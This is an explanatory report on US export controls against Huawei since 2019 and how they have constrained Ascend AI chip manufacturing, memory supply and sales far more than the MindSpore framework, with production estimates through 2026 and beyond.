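# US export controls on Huawei and their effect on MindSpore and Ascend

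## Huawei's AI chips and software, and the 2019 Entity List listing

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, China, makes telecommunications equipment and smartphones. It also designs AI processors called Ascend and develops MindSpore, an open-source framework for building, training and running AI models. Since May 2019, the United States has applied its export-control law to the company in several steps. The first restricted what suppliers could sell to Huawei. Later steps restricted who could manufacture its chips and which competing AI chips American firms could sell in China, and a 2025 warning limited who could use Ascend processors without legal risk. These measures have constrained Huawei's hardware much more than its software, partly because of how an AI computing system fits together and partly because of how American law defines the goods it controls.

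### The layers of an AI computing system

The bottom layer is the die, a single piece of processed silicon that carries the arithmetic circuits. Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, designs the die and, like most chip designers, sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. In 2019 that foundry was TSMC of Taiwan, the largest in the world, which also makes processors for Nvidia, the American market leader in AI chips. The main Chinese foundry is SMIC. HiSilicon had relied on two American suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, for the specialised software needed to design chips.

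High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the die. It is stacked memory that feeds the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. An AI chip consists of one or more dies and their memory in a single package. Foreign parts remained important to Ascend for years. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of a later model, the 910C, and found dies from TSMC, components from Samsung and SK Hynix, and an older type of HBM.

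The Ascend 910 was the first Ascend chip for training large models. Huawei (2019) put its speed at 256 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with a maximum power draw of 310 watts. Each of the chip's 32 matrix units completes 4,096 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, which gives the advertised speed at about one billion cycles per second. Huawei sells the processor only as part of accelerator cards, servers and cloud services, so Tan (2019), in *Huawei steps up its AI game with the Ascend 910*, calls the company a "systems house" and not a component supplier.

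An AI model is a long series of mathematical operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each kind of chip needs its own efficient code for each operation. The chip's maker normally writes this layer of software. Nvidia's is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, which Huawei (2018) described as a library of such operations and a toolkit for writing new ones.

The top layer is the AI framework, which developers use to describe a model in a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code. The framework translates that description into operations for the chip, calculates how each parameter should change during training, and divides the job among many processors. Facebook, now Meta, created PyTorch, the most widely used framework today, and Google created TensorFlow. Both companies publish the code free of charge. MindSpore is Huawei's equivalent. Huawei designed it around Ascend, but it also runs on other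 companies' processors, and Huawei has supplied drivers that let PyTorch and TensorFlow run on its own chips, as TechInsights noted in an early review of the product line.

### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists these as items located in the United States, items of US origin wherever they are, foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and certain foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software.

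Whether an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will receive it. Ordinary commercial goods fall into a catch-all class called EAR99 and usually need no licence, even for export to China.

The Entity List changes the export rules for particular recipients. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, may add an organisation if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee adds names by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove or modify an entry.

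### The listing of May 2019

Huawei's listing took effect on 16 May 2019, on grounds unrelated to AI. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied chiefly on a 13-count federal indictment in New York. The indictment accused Huawei of causing goods, technology and banking services to flow from the United States to Iran without the licences required by US sanctions law, and of conspiring to obstruct the officials who enforced those sanctions. The same rule listed 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 destinations, including HiSilicon, the designer of Ascend. BIS reasoned that Huawei would otherwise use the affiliates to evade the restriction.

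From that day, a supplier anywhere in the world needed a licence to provide a listed Huawei company with any item subject to the EAR. BIS would review applications under a "presumption of denial", and it withdrew the standing exceptions that sometimes make a licence unnecessary. Only shipments already on their way could continue under the old terms. The law firm Covington's *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019) stresses that the requirement covered even non-sensitive EAR99 goods and the release of controlled technology to Huawei's representatives wherever they were.

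Four days later BIS softened the measure with a 90-day temporary general licence. According to White & Case's *US designates Huawei to Entity List, issues Temporary General License* (2019), it partly restored the earlier rules for four activities:

- keeping existing networks and equipment running
- supporting existing handsets
- cybersecurity research and the disclosure of vulnerabilities
- work on 5G standards in recognised bodies

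In August BIS extended this licence to 18 November 2019. The four categories protected rural American network operators and people who already owned Huawei phones. None covered parts or design tools for a new AI processor. Barrett (2019), in *Huawei Launches New A.I. Chip As Company Enters ‘Battle Mode’ To Survive*, therefore described the extension too broadly as allowing American companies to supply Huawei with vital components.

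Also in August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries* (2019) added 46 more affiliates, effective from the 19th, bringing the total to 115 Huawei companies. The list's growth reflects a weakness in its design, which is that an entry applies only to the organisation it names. Covington noted that unlisted subsidiaries are not automatically covered, although suppliers must take care that goods do not pass through them to a listed company. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule to close this gap by extending such controls to affiliates of certain listed entities, but then suspended it. The suspension lasts until 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

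### Why TSMC could keep making Ascend dies

For Huawei's AI chips, the most important limit on the 2019 listing was the treatment of foreign-made goods. A chip made in Taiwan was not of US origin, so it came under the EAR only if controlled American content made up more than 25 per cent of its value, or if it met one of the narrower tests. One of these, the direct product rule, applied in 2019 only to products of certain sensitive American technology.

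The calculation favoured TSMC. Covington explained that "controlled" content meant content that would itself need a licence for export to the destination, in this case China, so ordinary American materials did not count towards the 25 per cent. Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a company calculating a foreign item's US content also leaves out the technology and source code used to design or produce it. A finished die worth $100 that contained $10 of controlled American material would therefore have 10 per cent US content, even if the factory could not have made it without American machines and the designer had drawn it with American software.

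On 23 May 2019, a week after the listing, TSMC announced that the US action did not affect its shipments to Huawei (Reuters, *Taiwan's TSMC says chip shipments to Huawei not affected by U.S. ban*, 2019). It planned to keep supplying HiSilicon throughout the year (Patterson, *TSMC to Keep Supplying Chips to Huawei*, 2019). TSMC continued these shipments until September 2020, when new US rules ended them.

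Synopsys and Cadence sold proprietary American chip design software, which is subject to the EAR regardless of the value of the resulting chip. At the launch of the Ascend 910 in August 2019, Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, acknowledged that the two companies could no longer work with Huawei. He expected lower efficiency and more work, but said there would always be alternative suppliers. The Ascend 910 also contains processor cores based on designs from the British company Arm, but Huawei held a perpetual licence to the version it used, according to a panel answer in CGTN's *Huawei unveils AI chip and computing framework* (2019), a recording of the event.

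### Why PyTorch and TensorFlow stayed available

The listing did not restrict the frameworks because its licence requirement applied to items subject to the EAR, and published software generally is not. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official text as of August 2026, unclassified software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exceptions are certain files for making firearms and encryption software that does not meet further conditions, and an ordinary AI framework falls under neither.

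The Linux Foundation (2019), a non-profit organisation that hosts many open-source projects, applied this reasoning to Huawei a week after the listing. It concluded that published software was "not relevant to the Entity List Ruling", and that the regulations also did not cover joint work on open code, attendance at meetings, or membership and sponsorship payments. The foundation had an interest in this conclusion because one of its members was a listed company, but the wording of the regulation supports it. The statement covered the foundation's own projects, which did not yet include PyTorch, but the legal argument applies equally to other published code. A separate legal analysis, *Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei*, concluded that the listing had a negligible effect on most open-source projects and a significant effect on most standards organisations, depending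 on how openly each worked.

After the listing, Huawei could still use the open-source core of Google's Android operating system, but it could not put Google's proprietary applications on new phone models. These applications include the Play Store, Gmail, YouTube and Maps, and a phone maker needs an agreement with Google to install them. Existing Huawei phones kept them. TechSpot's *Google warns against sideloading its apps on new Huawei devices* (2020) reported that models launched after 16 May 2019 could not be certified for them. Xu told reporters at the August launch that revenue from smart devices might fall more than $10 billion short of expectations that year.

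BIS restricted the supply of items subject to the EAR, but it did not ban all collaboration with Huawei. Google overstated the law when it explained the loss by saying that the listing prohibited all American companies from collaborating with Huawei, in a statement reproduced by CnTechPost's *Google warns users of risks of sideloading its apps on Huawei devices* (2020). Huawei's engineers went on contributing to American open-source projects, which a ban on collaboration would have prevented. Huawei could also still download, modify and redistribute PyTorch and TensorFlow, but it could not count on private technical help from their American creators where that help involved unpublished technology.

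### The origin and launch of MindSpore

News coverage of MindSpore's launch often linked it to the US restrictions. *Huawei launches own AI computing framework* (Ma, 2019) described it as an attempt to build a better alternative to TensorFlow "amid US government restrictions" and a way to strengthen in-house research while the ban continued. Such coverage can give the impression that sanctions produced MindSpore.

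Huawei announced MindSpore on 10 October 2018 at its annual conference in Shanghai, seven months before the Entity List listing, so the listing cannot have been the original reason for developing it. In the same presentation, Huawei introduced CANN and the Ascend series, and described the combination of chip, operator library and framework that it still uses. Forrester's *Key Takeaways From Huawei Connect 2018* lists MindSpore and CANN among the announcements, along with two chips, the Ascend 910 and 310. Huawei launched MindSpore and the Ascend 910 together on 23 August 2019 and promised to open the framework's source code in the first quarter of 2020, which it did that March.

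In 2019, Xu gave technical and commercial reasons for developing MindSpore. Asked why Huawei needed its own framework when TensorFlow and PyTorch existed, he said that neither could serve phones, local "edge" equipment and cloud data centres alike. Huawei also claimed that an Ascend 910 with MindSpore trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, about twice as fast as competing cards with TensorFlow. The comparison changes both the chip and the framework, so it cannot show how much MindSpore contributed, but it fits Huawei's commercial aim of selling the whole system.

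Xu also said the listing had had "no impact" on Huawei's AI strategy or products. He had good reason to say so in front of customers, and in the same week Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told staff in a memo that the company faced a "live or die moment". But the claim is believable for the two products on stage, because Huawei had published their specifications and purpose the year before and TSMC was still making the dies.

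A weaker form of the sanctions argument is still plausible. Long before 2019, Huawei had prepared for a break with American suppliers under what it called its "spare tyre" policy. RUSI's *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions*, a commentary from a British defence institute, traces the idea to the early 2000s and connects it with HiSilicon, which Huawei founded in 2004, and with the operating system that Huawei began to design in 2012. MindSpore would fit this policy, but the commentary does not mention MindSpore, and Huawei's launch statements do not give the policy as a motive. The listing may also have influenced Huawei's decision to publish MindSpore's code. In 2018 Huawei spoke only of an open "ecosystem". It promised to make MindSpore open source three months after the listing, when Xu said that the company had not yet settled its open-source strategy.

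The listing clearly made MindSpore more important to Huawei. In 2018 it was a late entrant competing with two strong, free frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. By August 2019 Huawei had lost its American chip-design tools and Google's phone services within a few months, and a framework it controlled was insurance against losing those two as well. The exemption for published software still protected Huawei's access to them, but it rested on a regulation to which Washington had already made exceptions. Developers outside Huawei had less reason to worry, since they could go on using the frameworks they knew. Xu said at the launch that MindSpore's biggest challenge was building an ecosystem of users and tools as attractive as those of the established frameworks.

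## How the controls restrict the making of Ascend chips

Under the 2019 listing, TSMC could keep making Ascend dies because BIS judged a foreign-made chip mainly by its American content. In 2020, BIS began judging Huawei's chips by the equipment used to make them, so TSMC had to stop. Later rules restricted the machines Chinese foundries can buy and the memory Huawei needs beside each die.

### The two foreign direct product rules of 2020

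In early 2020 TSMC was still turning HiSilicon's Ascend designs into dies, on production lines that included American equipment. BIS used that equipment to bring the finished dies under the EAR, through a foreign direct product rule that took effect on 15 May 2020. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), a foreign-made chip became subject to the EAR if it met two conditions:

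- the plant, or a "major component" of it, was itself the direct product of specified American technology or software
- Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced or developed the technology or software behind the chip, such as its design

A major component meant any equipment essential to making the chip to Huawei's specifications, including testing equipment. Equipment built outside the United States also counted if it was derived from the specified American technology. An Ascend die from TSMC therefore met both conditions, however little American material it contained, and TSMC needed a licence to ship it once it knew the die was going to Huawei. TSMC could still ship dies already in production before 15 May without a licence until 14 September 2020.

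The condition about design still let Huawei buy chips that other companies had designed, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap on 17 August 2020. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) covers items that such a plant makes "no matter from whose design". A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the item will go into anything Huawei produces, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the deal. BIS rejected requests to exempt older manufacturing processes and to move the September deadline to November. It kept the presumption of denial, except for items that can support only telecommunications below the 5G level, which it reviews case by case.

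The May rule was enough to stop TSMC from legally supplying Ascend dies, because Huawei designs them. The August rule mattered more for parts that Huawei does not design, above all HBM. As worded, it barred a Korean memory maker with American-derived equipment from knowingly supplying Huawei without a licence, although the company could still sell HBM to other Chinese customers. The Commerce Department (2020) also announced the listing of 38 more Huawei affiliates, many of them cloud companies.

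The controls cut Huawei off from TSMC at a bad time. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Washington research institute CSIS, recounts that Beijing had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years. Huawei had planned to meet that demand with an AI chip made by TSMC. When it no longer could, Nvidia took the business.

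### SMIC and the equipment controls

Huawei's remaining foundry was SMIC, which has made chips on a 7-nanometre (nm) process in Shanghai since July 2021. Names such as "7 nm" refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors. The foreign direct product rule applies to a SMIC plant with American-derived machines just as it does to TSMC, and CSIS describes SMIC's 7 nm production on American equipment as illegal. But American officials can do little to stop a Chinese foundry from delivering chips to a Chinese customer, though they have more power over the machines the foundry must import.

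In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* restricted sales of certain chipmaking equipment to China, along with supplies for advanced chip production there. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, introduced its own restrictions in 2023, and BIS widened its equipment controls that October.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on a wafer, the silicon disc from which a foundry cuts its dies. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls have kept all of them out of China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have to print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass slows production, raises its cost and adds a chance of error.

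In a 2026 comparison by the research institute Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm-class process this decade, and TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead in density.

The main limit on how many wafers SMIC could process was a shortage of American tools for depositing and etching material and inspecting the result, not a shortage of lithography machines. According to CSIS's industry sources, SMIC had enough DUV lithography machines at the end of 2024 for 85,000 wafers a month across two plants, but it produced only about 20,000 a month at 7 nm. The shortage of inspection tools also held down its yield, the share of dies that work, because engineers need those tools to find the causes of defects.

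CSIS put the yield for the Ascend 910B at about 20 per cent. A wafer holds roughly 80 of these dies, each about 666 square millimetres, so about 16 per wafer were fully functional. The *Financial Times* reported a 40 per cent yield in February 2025. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggested that it might include chips that work at reduced performance.

Defects reduce the yield of large dies most, because each die has more area in which a defect can fall. If defects fall at random, the yield is about e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. CSIS's figure of a 20 per cent yield implies a D of about 0.24. At the same defect rate, a die of 400 square millimetres would have a yield of about 38 per cent. More dies would also fit on each wafer, so the foundry would get more than 50 good dies per wafer instead of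 16.

This arithmetic probably explains the design of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, whereas the 910C of 2025 has two of about 665. Epoch AI attributes the change to Huawei's growing dependence on SMIC. The 950's yield may differ from the calculated figure because SMIC makes the chip on a newer process.

The equipment shortage has eased. CSIS reported that in early 2025 SMIC received American-built tools that other Chinese plants, including one of Huawei's, had stockpiled. SMIC then aimed for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at only 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. It still concluded that SMIC would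 no longer be the bottleneck for Ascend.

### The TSMC dies, the memory stockpile and the rules that followed

TSMC made many Ascend dies for Huawei after the 2020 cut-off, through an intermediary and in violation of the export controls, so Huawei did not have to wait for SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies, while government officials told CSIS that it made more than 2 million. Each 910C contains two dies, so these totals would be enough for between 1 million and 1.45 million chips before any losses in packaging, the step that joins dies and memory in one unit.

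In January 2025 BIS responded with what CSIS calls the Foundry Rule. The 2020 rule applied only if the foundry knew that a chip was going to Huawei, so it did little to stop orders placed in another company's name. The Foundry Rule introduced a system of approved companies for advanced chip production, and a foundry must now establish who its customer is before it can treat an order as unrestricted. CSIS expected this to end Chinese AI companies' access to TSMC for chips above the control thresholds, if the approved companies were honest. In September 2025, however, SemiAnalysis believed that TSMC was still making Huawei's networking chips and server processors, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend.

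Chinese buyers also stockpiled memory before the controls on it took full effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), announced on 2 December 2024, restricted sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China. Suppliers had to comply fully by 31 December, but the plan had leaked to the press in August, so buyers had early warning. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in the month between the announcement and the compliance date.

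A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. But the new rules made both stockpiles hard to replace. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was only beginning to produce HBM. It was not on the Entity List in September 2025, and it had stockpiled several years' worth of tools.

### Estimates of output in 2024 and 2025

Huawei does not publish production figures for Ascend, and outside estimates differ widely. Patel and colleagues estimate output at 507,000 units in 2024, mostly the 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. US officials estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025.

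The official figure looks too low. Even on CSIS's pessimistic numbers for SMIC (20,000 wafers a month, 16 good dies on each and a quarter of chips lost in packaging), 200,000 910Cs would take only about 14 per cent of SMIC's 7 nm capacity. Huawei could also use the TSMC dies, and according to SemiAnalysis its output in these two years would have been much lower without them. Leaving those dies out would bring an estimate closer to the official figure but would understate what Huawei could deliver.

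Epoch AI estimated 800,000 units for 2025, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because several of its inputs come from SemiAnalysis. Huawei has also provided a partial check. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports the company's statement in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910C chips. A supernode is a group of processors linked closely enough to work as one machine, and the full version holds 384. If all 1,000 were full-sized, they would contain about 384,000 910Cs. That is consistent with the higher estimates but does not disprove the official one, since it also includes chips delivered in 2026.

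### Why memory limits output in 2026

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 because the foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would run out and CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It calculated that the available dies would be enough for more than 5 million if HBM were unlimited. It also noted that China had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls, but had not asked for access to TSMC or to lithography tools.

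Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million units. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the same number as Huawei's own expectation. Epoch AI built up its total from each source of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining stock of foreign HBM | 430,000 |
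| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is close to what SemiAnalysis had predicted. The two forecasts' totals differ mostly because of the 950PR, which Huawei designed without HBM to get around the shortage. That chip makes up half of the estimated output. SemiAnalysis had considered chips without HBM but dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

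The number of 910Cs depends on how much of the stockpile Huawei received. Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It subtracts about 7.6 million for the chips that Huawei had already made. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 910Cs, or 280,000 after packaging losses of 20 per cent. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 because it believes that smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. If Huawei received only 70 per cent of the stacks, the same calculation gives 130,000 fewer chips. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates "highly uncertain and speculative", and they account for 230,000 of the 1.5 million units.

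Unit counts also overstate Huawei's computing capacity. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its advertised speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. The 1.5 million Ascend chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia come to 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and the uncertainty range goes no higher than 6 per cent. The real gap is probably larger, because the comparison ignores software, and Huawei's CANN is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

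### The Ascend 950 and the chips planned after it

Huawei makes the 950 in two versions with the same compute dies but different memory. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which mostly requires arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires repeatedly reading its parameters from memory. The 950PR is for the first stage, where slow memory matters less. The 950DT has faster memory for the second stage and for training.

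Huawei describes the memory in both versions as its own, but Epoch AI thinks CXMT may supply both kinds. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the compute dies to be HBM, and the chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the processor, is half that of the older 910C.

| Chip | Timing | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
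| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | Not stated | 14.4 TB/s |

The 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion. No authoritative price exists for the 950DT, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, half of what it assumes for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei would then be a more serious competitor for generating answers than for training, if it could make enough 950DTs.

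Huawei is trying to bring its Ascend products to market faster. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the date for offering Ascend 950 clusters to cloud customers in China, and 30 November for other markets. At its annual conference that September, Huawei also brought its next chip forward by nine months, according to Cooter's *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) reports that this version, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027.

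An earlier launch does not give Huawei more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each 960DT needs as much HBM as three of the 96 GB 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, so a fixed supply would yield a third as many chips. Huawei conceded at the same conference that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Chinese memory production should grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then the equipment controls would matter more than the memory controls. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation up to the 970, but SMIC's next process will probably increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both make manufacturing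 failures more likely. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

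## Limits on AI chip sales and the 2025 warning against using Ascend

The manufacturing controls limited how many Ascend chips Huawei could make. Over the same years, the United States also restricted the AI chips that Nvidia and others could sell in China, which gave Chinese companies more reason to want Huawei's. BIS defines the restricted chips in a category called 3A090, and it cited the same category in May 2025 when it warned companies worldwide against using Ascend.

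### How category 3A090 measures a chip

BIS created the 3A090 category in October 2022. It covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and whose speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was at least 4,800. The connection speed mattered because thousands of chips train a large model together and constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and the newer H100 both met these conditions.

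Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that kept the arithmetic speed needed for AI but cut the connection to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and defined the category by arithmetic alone, under the name total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. Manufacturers' advertised speeds normally count both operations, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

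| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 (16-bit) | 15,824 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 (16-bit) | 2,368 |
| Ascend 910 (2019) | 256 (16-bit) | 4,096 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 |

The Ascend 950 also performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which again gives a TPP of 8,000. Halving the length of the numbers typically doubles the speed, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different precision.

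A data-centre chip falls in the stricter part of the category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could replace one large restricted chip with several small unrestricted ones. The original Ascend 910 has a TPP below 4,800 but would still fall under 3A090.a unless its dies covered more than about 692 square millimetres.

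A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips of lower density. These have either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

### What Nvidia could sell in China

The 2023 revision ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800 in China. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just below the new limits. Its TPP is 2,368, against a limit of 2,400, and its performance density is 2.9 on a die of about 814 square millimetres, against a limit of 3.2. The limits did not cover memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100 has. The H20 was therefore a weak chip for training but a good one for generating answers.

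In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well. It reversed this decision in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, at the end of July, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. US policy does not explain why sales stayed low after the government had agreed to allow them.

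President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. This includes the H200 but not Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. BIS also requires a third-party laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant to list remote users in China and seven other places. In January 2026, Chinese officials again discouraged purchases, telling companies to buy the H200 only when necessary.

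### Overseas data centres and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies had another way to use Nvidia's best chips, which was to rent them in other countries. A company in Beijing can train a model on servers in Malaysia without any chip entering China, so a control on physical shipments did not stop it. Chinese technology firms turned to data centres in Southeast Asia for this reason, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

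BIS first dealt with chips that Chinese companies bought for their own foreign operations. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever it operates. Trade lawyers told Liu that this clarified existing law, but China's commerce ministry attacked it as a new abuse of export controls.

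The rule on rented computing came in November, after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provided computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. BIS (2026) attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

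Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions, which took effect on 19 November:

- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, except for certain customers with US headquarters.
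- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside 3A090.

The provision on foundries hardly changes Huawei's position, since Huawei had already lost legal access to TSMC, but it matters more to Huawei's Chinese competitors. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that TSMC suspended some of those competitors' advanced orders and steered them towards much older processes. These companies may now compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited capacity.

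### How demand moved towards Ascend

Nvidia had gained much of its Chinese business when Huawei lost TSMC in 2020, and the limits on Nvidia gave Huawei a chance to win some of it back. AsiaOne, citing unnamed sources, reports that by late 2026 Tencent was considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips that year, so half would be at least 15 billion yuan. Alibaba and ByteDance were also redirecting money, but none of the three had settled on an amount because they did not know how strictly Washington would enforce the November rule.

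Huawei will get only part of this money. One source expected Huawei to remain Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2027, while others said Tencent might spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba planned to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance planned to spend more on chips of its own design, but would also keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese supplier. Some of the demand may disappear. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall.

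Huawei also cannot fill all its existing orders. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight component supplies. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, although DeepSeek may not receive them all in one year.

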